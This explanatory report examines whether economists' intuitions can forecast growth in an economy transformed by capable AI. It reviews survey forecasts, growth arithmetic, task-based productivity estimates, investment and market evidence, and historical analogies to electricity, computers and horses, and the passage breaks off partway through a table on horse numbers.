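# Can present economic intuitions predict an economy dominated by increasingly capable AI?

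## The question and the economics it needs

The economics of artificial intelligence (AI) studies how machines that perform mental work affect output, wages, employment and the distribution of income. It belongs to growth economics, which tries to explain why economies get larger over decades. Most of what economists know about growth comes from economies in which people do the work, machines help them, and output rises by a few percent a year. Economists have used this experience to form economic intuitions, which are quick judgements about what an economy will do, learned from theory and past cases and used without working through a model. One is that growth returns to its usual rate once a new technology has spread. Another is that workers who lose a task to a machine find something else to do.

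Economists and AI researchers now disagree widely about how far such judgements apply to AI. Their forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Some of the gap arises because the forecasts measure different things. The lowest figure, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, refers to American productivity, while the highest, from the research group Epoch AI, is the total growth of world output in a model. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) also quotes Epoch's lead author as saying that he does not personally expect growth of 30 percent a year in the United States over the next ten years. But the forecasters were all looking at the same technology, and adjusting the definitions does not close a gap of that size.

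### Capability, consequence and speed

A forecast of AI's effect on growth depends on how capable AI will become, what sort of economy follows from a given level of capability, and how long the economy takes to get there once the capability exists. The same forecast of 0.1 percentage points could come from someone who doubts that AI will improve much, someone who expects excellent AI that firms are slow to adopt, or someone who thinks that even full adoption would yield little.

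*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, describing such predictions as joint forecasts of AI capability and diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. Its survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public therefore asked for conditional forecasts as well as ordinary ones. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what would follow if a stated event happened, regardless of how likely that event is. For these forecasts, respondents read a description of what AI could do by 2030 and predicted the economy that would result.

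Other economists treat AI capability as an assumption. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) describes a September 2025 conference whose speakers had to assume that AI already matched the brightest human minds and work out what it would do to their own field. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, run several paths of AI capability through one model. By 2030, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth on the modest path, while on the extreme path it performs almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 percent.

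How fast AI changes the economy is a separate question, because a capable system still has to be adopted. AI Frontiers gives the example of medical imaging, where AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' payment codes. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the growth economist Charles Jones accepts that capabilities will keep rising very fast but still expects only a modest effect on total growth in the medium term.

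Karger and colleagues find that people disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they hold different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. This goes against the view, which they credit Cunningham with stating most clearly, that the whole dispute is about capability. If it were, more and better tests of AI systems would settle it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the divergence to bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that hold back total output however plentiful everything else becomes. A survey of opinion cannot show who is right, but it does suggest that two people could agree completely about AI capabilities and still expect very different economies. Economic intuitions are mostly claims about consequences and speed, so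 they can mislead us about both.

### The arithmetic of growth

Because growth compounds, an economy that grows at a yearly rate g is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 116 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 50 |
| 15% | 5 | 16.5 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 8.8 |

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which Jones (2026) uses as the baseline in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. At that rate, output per person grows almost twentyfold in 150 years. Total output grew faster because the population grew too. Economists use the term explosive growth for rates about ten times today's, and usually set the threshold at 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the same increase in output per person would take a little over eleven years.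 A low forecast of an extra 0.1 points on top of 2 percent would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to about 33.

A higher level of output is easy to confuse with a higher rate of growth. Cunningham's summary of a 2023 paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek gives an example of each. In the first, AI makes the economy 18 percent more productive over ten years, which adds about 1.7 points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. In the second, AI also speeds up innovation, which adds one point to annual growth indefinitely. That extra point would take about seventeen years to match the one-off gain, and would keep adding to output after that. A burst of fast growth is therefore weak evidence that the growth rate has permanently risen.

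A lasting change would be a new growth regime, meaning a long period in which output grows by the same mechanism and at a roughly typical rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that near-constant growth in output per person "is not a fact of nature" but a description of particular countries in a particular period, and that the world's growth rate has risen over the past five centuries. Steady growth looks like a law because the industrial economies have been in one regime for about two centuries.

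### What goes into output

Capital is anything produced that people then use in production, such as machines, buildings, chips and software. Labour is work done by people. In a café, the espresso machine is capital and the barista's hours are labour. A production function gives the output that results from a given quantity of each input, much as a recipe gives the number of pancakes you can make from certain amounts of flour and eggs. For a whole economy, economists write Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour.

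Diminishing returns set in when one input grows and the others do not. Macmillan's *Production in the Short Run*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a café where a second barista adds less than the first because they share the only espresso machine and the second gets in the first one's way. CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* gives figures for a farming economy with a fixed amount of land, where 800 farmers grow 504,000 kilograms of grain, or 630 each. If their number doubles to 1,600, the harvest rises by only 54 percent and the average falls to 486 kilograms. The amount each new farmer adds falls faster than the average, from 415 kilograms when the number grows from 800 to 1,000 to just 10 when it grows from 2,800 to 3,000.

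This intuition depends on some input staying fixed. Trammell and Korinek assume, as most growth economists do, that doubling every input doubles output. Capital has diminishing returns in an ordinary economy because the number of workers does not rise along with the number of machines. If machines could do the workers' part, the intuition would hold only if some other input, such as land, were fixed.

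Output can also grow faster than inputs. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that more capital or labour does not explain. A café that rearranges its counter so that the same barista and machine serve more customers has raised its TFP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that in American private business outside farming, capital input grew by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. Combined input grew by 1.7 percent and output by 2.6 percent. TFP growth accounts for the remaining 0.8 percentage points, with the small mismatch due to rounding.

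Total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder that combines several things. The notes to the St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* mention technological change, efficiency, the scale of production and the movement of resources between uses. TFP also doesn't capture everything a technology contributes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software and research as capital, so a firm that buys AI software raises measured capital input, and only the gain beyond that capital's measured contribution appears as productivity.

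Much of the disagreement over AI is about another quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another's, and buyers then use 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. Trammell and Korinek illustrate an elasticity of zero with a pair of shoes. However cheap left shoes become, nobody wants more of them than of right shoes. Brown eggs and white eggs are near the other extreme, since most cooks will buy whichever costs less.

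The value 1 is the dividing line, and a standard production function shows why:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A and B measure how effective each unit of capital and labour is, respectively, and ρ sets the elasticity σ through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If A, B and L all equal 1 and capital grows from 1 to 100, the effect on output depends heavily on σ. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, from 0.5 to 0.99, but further capital can never raise it past 1 because labour has become the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 2, output grows about thirtyfold, from 4 to 121.

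Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1 in a range of places and periods. Growth models usually treat this elasticity as a structural parameter, meaning that it stays fixed when technology or policy changes. But the estimates come from economies whose machines could not do most of what people do.

### Intuition, theory, model and calibration

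This report distinguishes four terms that people often use loosely. An intuition is the quick judgement already described. A theory is a general account of why something happens. A model is a simplified economy, usually a set of equations, that an economist uses to work out what a theory implies. The economist deliberately leaves out most of the world. CORE Econ's *Economic models* describes the skill of modelling as separating the features that matter for a question from the details that do not. Calibration is fitting the model's numbers to data.

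Acemoglu's forecast, as Cunningham sets it out, uses all four. The intuition might be that a technology that affects few tasks cannot change a whole economy much. The theory is Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide gain from cheaper tasks is roughly the cost saving multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy. The model divides the economy into tasks. For the calibration, Acemoglu took estimates that AI could affect 20 percent of American tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks. The labour saving on each averages 27 percent, or about 15 percent of the task's full cost. Multiplying that saving by the 4.6 percent share gives a TFP gain of 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year.

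Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and obtained a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much. Economists who share a theory can therefore reach very different estimates, and a precise figure may rest on a handful of disputed inputs.

Kydland (2018) compared a model to a thermometer. People trust a thermometer because it reads correctly in ice water and boiling water, and economists should likewise check that a model gives roughly correct answers to questions whose answers are already known. Jones and Tonetti follow this practice for AI. They fit a growth model to the historical record of automation and then run it forward under two calibrations, one of which treats AI as a continuation of past patterns. They describe the results as "inherently speculative". A good fit to past automation gives little assurance about an economy dominated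 by increasingly capable AI, just as a thermometer checked at 0 and 100 degrees may be wrong in a furnace.

### Tools and systems that help to build their successors

Most intuitions about technology are about tools, which let a worker do more. An accountant with a spreadsheet gets through more accounts than one with a ledger, but an accountant still has to operate each spreadsheet. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek treat AI as this kind of tool when they calculate that output would rise 18 percent if AI made cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and cognitive work made up 60 percent of the economy (0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). The number of workers still limits output in their calculation.

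Software that keeps the accounts without an accountant removes that limit for bookkeeping. A firm that wants twice as much bookkeeping runs twice as many copies. In the production function, capital has begun to act as labour. Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-replicate", because the machines' output can pay for more machines and no additional people are needed. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do all or nearly all the work people do. Trammell and Korinek apply the term to cognitive tasks only.

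Self-improving AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. In lecture slides that share his paper's title, Jones describes a loop in which AI agents automate most coding, which leads to better algorithms and then to better agents. Trammell and Korinek say that such capital can "self-improve", and they find that this has a stronger effect in growth models than self-replication alone.

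The boundary is a matter of degree. Lathes have long cut parts for other lathes, and engineers design computer chips on computers, but people have been necessary at every step. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix very quickly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. Growth depends on how much of the loop continues to need people.

As of December 2026, AI has features of both a tool and a self-improving system. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading AI laboratories, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, though people still direct it. AI is less capable at physical work, and AI Frontiers observed in May that robots still struggled to fold laundry.

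## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

The fullest record of what economists now expect is a survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have predicted events unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

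Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take up to five days, robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can, and household robots can wash dishes as fast as people do.

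In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds and workers. Autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months and create, for example, bespoke cancer cures. AI does at least as well as any human freelance software engineer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper. A single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts, while other agents run the publisher and the studio with the skill of highly competent chief executives. Robots can wash dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people, and can do the full range of factory work. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as the people who do the work today. The scenarios describe only capabilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt them.

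On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They therefore put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent. Yet their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the 2.4 percent average of the five years before the forecast.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030, all things considered | Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | Growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid (80% range) |
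|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

The conditional forecasts explain the apparent inconsistency between these numbers. The median economist expected growth to 2030 of 2.0 percent if progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent. The median forecast is only 0.6 points higher in the moderate scenario, where software can complete a week's work and cars drive themselves anywhere, than in the slow one, where AI is a capable assistant.

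Even the growth forecast for the rapid scenario has precedent in the United States, where growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, though the population was growing faster then. An economy growing at 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would be about 25 percent larger by 2050, according to Karger and colleagues. No group's median forecast was close to 30 percent. Still, these economists are more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Eight of the nine other forecasts that the researchers collected were for growth of between 1.9 and 2.1 percent to 2030.

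### The reasons respondents gave

Economists who expected modest growth most often argued that firms take a long time to adopt technology. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which spread decades before productivity rose. Many also expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gain. Others thought that power plants, chips and data centres would take years to build, or noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some worried that rapid progress could itself reduce output by causing unrest or war, or by leading many people to stop working.

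The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote mostly about science. They expected AI to make discoveries that would outweigh all these obstacles. Some doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

Leading economists gave similar reasons in an earlier poll by the Kent Clark Center, which asked whether a decade of AI use would substantially raise growth over the following two decades. Barry Eichengreen thought the timing was about right, given how long people had taken to adapt to earlier technologies. Asked whether AI would have a bigger effect than the internet, Richard Thaler doubted it, questioning why AI should "move the needle" if the internet and smartphones had not. Caroline Hoxby wrote that she had not yet seen any analysis she found convincing. Eichengreen and Thaler both relied on economic intuition, predicting AI's effects from those of earlier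 technologies without a model of AI itself.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Karger and colleagues invited thousands of experts, but only a small fraction took part. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less published in the top journals than those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers for experience and region, which made little difference to the growth forecasts but cannot correct for whatever else makes someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

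The medians also don't show how unsure people were. Karger and colleagues found that about 84 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Another 16 percent came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and just 0.2 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. They base their claim that economists disagree more about the consequences of AI than about its progress on the last two figures. Their method exaggerates this contrast somewhat because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two is likelier counts as disagreement about consequences.

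AI has also advanced since the survey closed, and the strongest systems can already do roughly the software work that the slow scenario describes for 2030. But if economists' forecasts for each scenario have not changed, even a much higher probability of the rapid scenario would raise their overall forecast by less than a percentage point.

### Debates that did not converge

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree this much move closer after hearing each other's arguments. The institute, which also worked on the 2026 survey, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. Initially, the median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert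 said 25 percent.

The participants then read each other's reasoning. They could win rewards for correctly predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a motive to understand its best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

The earlier forecasts may have failed to converge because participants had dozens of other questions to answer and little time for this one. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Twenty-two people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months, and had to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

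The Asterisk essay's author is sceptical of explosive growth but thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. The magazine published a debate on the subject between Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection?*, in 2023, and three years later the author still hears the same points about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence.

To raise their probability of explosive growth from 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), a superforecaster would need evidence about six times as likely to turn up in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that is not. The essay's example of an argument is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, in which growth passes 20 percent under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. Economists could write that model in either kind of world, so its existence should hardly change anyone's mind.

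If arguments change forecasts so little, the forecasts mostly reflect what people already believed. According to the essay, those beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI. An economist who has spent a career studying economies that grow at 2 percent a year will naturally start by expecting low growth. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit stubbornness, and neither exercise can distinguish the two. The superforecasters' good record doesn't show who is right either, because they earned it on questions with much nearer deadlines than 2100.

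### From a judgement to a number

Published forecasts usually come from an explicit calculation, so readers can see where the starting assumptions enter. Cunningham collected fourteen of them from 2023 to 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds 2.8 percentage points or less to annual growth. The other two forecast 18 and 30 points, and both come from models in which machines eventually take over all tasks.

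The agreement among the twelve forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them share a method. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank base forecasts on Acemoglu's 2024 framework. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses his 23 percent figure for profitable automation. If that figure is wrong, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

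MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs behind Acemoglu's estimate and the much larger one that Aghion and Bunel got from the same formula:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
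| Average saving on labour | 27% | 40% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

On Acemoglu's numbers, in an economy that produces $100 of output, $20 comes from tasks that AI could affect, and firms can profitably automate $4.60 of that. Labour accounts for $2.46 of the $4.60, and AI saves 27 percent of the labour, or 66 cents. The economy can then produce the same output for 66 cents less, a productivity gain of 0.66 percent. (The 0.71 percent quoted earlier comes from a labour share of about 57 percent.) On Aghion and Bunel's numbers, AI could affect $60 of output, firms can profitably automate $30 of that, labour accounts for $17.10 of the $30, and the saving is $6.84.

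The tenfold gap arises because the formula multiplies several smaller differences together. Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice his, their cost saving is one and a half times his, and their labour share is slightly higher. Each of these choices is defensible.

Each input is also a judgement that someone could make without a formula. The first is about what AI can do, and both papers base it on research into the tasks that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could help with. The second is about how readily firms will adopt AI, so an economist who has in mind how slowly factories switched to electricity will choose a low number. Acemoglu made a further judgement when he lowered his estimate to 0.53 percent, arguing that the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

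The most important judgement, though, is the choice of formula. If AI could affect every task, firms automated all of them, and the labour cost fell to zero, a labour share of 57 percent would give a gain of 57 percent, or about 4.6 percent a year for ten years. No assumptions about AI can make this formula produce growth of 30 percent a year, because it counts only the saving on work people do today. It leaves out machines that build more machines or speed up research. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel themselves expect the gains to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

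The MIT Stone Center also includes the inputs that Jones, Sacher and colleagues used for their extreme path. In that path, AI affects half of all tasks, automation spreads to 60 percent of the cases within them, and productivity rises by more than 120 percent in each case. The simple formula then gives a gain of about 14 percent in the level of output over six years. Growth would be exceptional during that period, but the gain would happen only once.

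### What investors seem to expect

Economists often treat market prices as forecasts because investors have money at stake. Expectations of rapid growth push up interest rates after inflation, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In standard models with typical parameter values, an extra percentage point of growth that people are certain will happen raises the rate by about one point. In spring 2026, thirty-year American government bonds paid about 2.7 percent above inflation, far less than we would expect if investors were confident of explosive growth.

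Low interest rates are weaker evidence that investors don't expect fast growth if that growth is uncertain. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) modelled an economy whose expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year but highly uncertain. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the risk increases demand for safe bonds and this holds the rate down. An investor could therefore think very fast growth quite possible and still accept a low return on a government bond.

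Wachter and Wachter's main evidence is investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. The companies would lose money on this unless they earned far more from AI than before, so Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to be for the spending to break even.

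They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the 2022 spending only replaced what wore out, the five companies must have owned about $620 billion of it. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which has to cover both a larger stock of equipment and three more years of replacement. In their model, the stock worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so productivity in the AI sector must have grown by a factor of

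(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The AI sector was about 3 percent of the economy beforehand, so this adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, or roughly a percentage point a year. That is well above Acemoglu's estimate and well below explosive growth. In another scenario from Wachter and Wachter, GDP grows an extra 58 percent by 2030, but this requires two more jumps of the same size. They assume a 50 percent chance of a jump in each of two years because that probability makes the outcome most uncertain. The investment data support the 5 percent estimate much better than the 58 percent scenario.

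Share prices imply higher long-run growth. In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06 percent of their share price. If investors want a return of about 8 percent a year after inflation and get only 1 percent from dividends, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. But the 8 percent assumes a 5-point reward for the risk of holding shares. With a 3-point reward, the same prices would imply growth of under 5 percent.

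Even if the arithmetic is right, investment is evidence only of what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks that telecoms companies built in the late 1990s for demand that never came. The companies could also be in a race, in which each expects to win most of the market and together they build more than it can use. Treating each company as the sole survivor still gives productivity factors between 2.0 and 6.1, so a race alone would not account for the spending. Managers might also be too cautious, in which case the true gain would be larger.

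High prices for AI shares could even reflect investors' fear that a sudden leap in AI will sharply reduce their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents largely wrote to Chen's specification, examines this possibility. In its main example, the leap raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25 percent poorer. AI companies do well in that event, so their shares work like insurance and investors will pay extra for them.

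In this model, a 1 percent yearly chance of such a leap is enough to make AI shares about twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. That figure depends on Chen's assumptions about how badly the household fares and how much it dislikes risk. But it means an investor who thinks a leap very unlikely could pay the same price for AI shares as one who expects years of rapid growth.

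## Arguments from electricity, computers and horses

Economists who doubt that AI will matter more than the internet are arguing from analogy. Many forecasts of modest growth rest on the same argument, which can be set out in four steps:

1. Electricity, the combustion engine, the computer and the internet all looked revolutionary.
2. None of them raised American growth per person above about 2 percent a year for long.
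3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. So AI will not raise growth above about 2 percent a year for long either.

Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies because they spread through most of the economy and lead to further inventions. Few people dispute that the earlier ones looked revolutionary. The argument depends on how much the growth record proves and whether AI is the same kind of technology.

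### A century and a half at 2 percent

In Jones's graph of American income per person since 1870, which Conversable Economist reproduces, the main departures from the 2 percent trend are the Great Depression and the Second World War. Americans adopted electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet during the period the graph covers. Many of these inventions automated parts of research, for instance by giving scientists better instruments, yet the long-run growth rate did not change. AI's ability to help with research is therefore not enough to show that its effect on growth will be different.

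Jones suggests in his lecture slides that growth may have stayed steady because inventions like electricity kept it from slowing down. In that case, electricity raised growth above what it would have been otherwise, and AI may be the next invention that keeps the economy growing at 2 percent for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

There are also very few cases. Jones lists five earlier technologies: electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. If each had a one in four chance of permanently raising the growth rate, independently of the others, the chance that none would is 0.75^5, or about 24 percent. If each had an even chance, it would be about 3 percent. The record is therefore good evidence that such technologies don't usually raise the growth rate, but weak evidence that they never do.

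An explanation of why growth stayed steady would be more useful than a run of five cases. In the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, Clancy sketches one based on work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose inventing things requires a great many tasks, all of them essential. Inventions get harder to find, so each task needs 1 percent more hours of work every year. Machines also take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and the people who did those tasks retrain for the ones that remain. Each remaining task gets about 1 percent more workers, just enough to offset the growing difficulty, so the economy keeps growing at 2 percent.

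In this model, automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth. Growth accelerates only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or take over all of them.

### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Economists who expect AI to spread slowly often cite the electric motor. The standard account is David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in 1881, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the following decade.

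The delay came from factory buildings designed around steam engines. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove its machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, this is why factories had many floors stacked around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which changed little. The large savings came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

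Getting the full benefit of electric motors usually required a new factory, and owners had no reason to scrap a steam-powered one that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs site by site. The large gains came in the 1920s, when TFP growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade. David links roughly half of that increase to electric motors. Even so, trend growth in national income per person stayed near 2 percent a year.

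David was responding to a puzzle about computers. The growth economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Standup Economist, *Solow's Computer Age Quote*). David pointed out that the microprocessor was about as old when he wrote as the power station had been in 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but it fell back about a decade later. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations for the puzzle. A simpler one than David's is that computers were still a small part of the economy's output and capital, so even rapid progress in them could not move the total much.

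It is unclear whether AI will take as long. Some causes of delay could be worse this time. David notes that a firm's data and procedures don't wear out as a building does, so the firm may never be forced to replace them. But Besiroglu argues that AI able to do everything a person can do could take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes to the way a firm works. A firm doesn't need to redesign its factory first if an AI system can step into an existing job. Today's systems can do this for some software work but very little physical work.

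A lag delays the gains but doesn't change their eventual size. Jones thinks AI's effects will take decades to arrive, but he still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Forecasts of a world without jobs

The mathematician Norbert Wiener expected automatic machines to cause unemployment so severe that the Depression would "seem a pleasant joke" (*Lessons from the First Automation Crisis*, The American Interest, 2020). According to Brozen's *Automation* (1966), Wiener made this prediction in 1949 about the coming decade, and witnesses repeated it to a congressional committee in the mid-1950s. By 1966 American unemployment was below 4 percent.

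In 1982, when unemployment was above 10 percent, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief warned of a "chronic increase" in unemployment from one business cycle to the next. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that the rate had since fallen to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods, although inequality, which also worried Leontief, did grow. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more.

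Herbert Simon, another Nobel laureate and a founder of AI research, was wrong about what machines would be able to do, although people often add him to this list. In a 1957 speech, he and Allen Newell predicted that machines would be able to handle the full range of problems open to the human mind within a "visible future" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, 2020). In 1960 he predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation (quoted in Langlois, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, 2002).

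Simon expected people to move to whatever work machines were relatively worst at, rather than lose their jobs. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at choosing investments but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the executives would handle grievances. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

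In the same letter, he forecast average income of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, doubling every twenty years, or growing about 3.5 percent a year. So although he expected machines to be capable of any job by 1985, he expected income to grow at less than twice the historical rate. In the 2026 survey, the median economist also forecast 3.5 percent growth for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, though in total output rather than average income.

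These failures are evidence against different claims. Wiener, Leontief and Hinton saw machines taking over some tasks and concluded that too little work would be left. That inference has failed repeatedly, and anyone who makes it again about today's AI should explain why it would now succeed. Simon's capability forecast failed because the machines did not arrive on time, and nobody has yet seen what happens to employment or growth once they do.

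### What someone in 1970 would have predicted

Jones observes that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. To test our intuitions, Conversable Economist asks whether someone who knew in 1970 that computing would become 100 million times cheaper would have predicted that growth would continue at 2 percent or that most workers would become obsolete.

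An increase of 100 million times is nearly 27 doublings, or about one every two years for half a century. Over that time, annual growth of 2 percent makes people only 2.7 times as rich. Many people would surely have wrongly predicted a larger gain.

The test shows that it is a mistake to infer how fast the economy will grow directly from how fast a technology improves. Technologists are especially prone to this mistake because they see the improvement firsthand. People could make a similar mistake with AI. Clancy noted in 2023 that the computing power devoted to AI had also increased about 100-million-fold in a decade, with no visible effect on economic growth.

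Computers became far faster after 1970, but they still did calculations. People had to decide what to calculate and do most of the other work, which is the main reason growth did not speed up. We therefore can't infer from the history of computing what would happen if machines could do every task, including research. Jones also distinguishes between these cases. He uses the computing comparison to argue that change will be slow, but calls faster growth "distinctly possible" if machines automate intelligence.

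The test's result also depends on which case we choose. The cautious forecast was right in 1970, but a cautious forecast about horses in 1900 would have been badly wrong.

### The horse comparison

Horses were still widely used in 1900 despite a great deal of new technology. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that a horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, which led some observers to expect that far fewer horses would be needed. Later, the railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But trains brought so much freight and so many passengers to stations that demand grew for horses to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses employed in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

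As combustion engines spread, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell 87 percent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

| Period | Fall in horses and mules | Average fall per year |
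|---|---|---|
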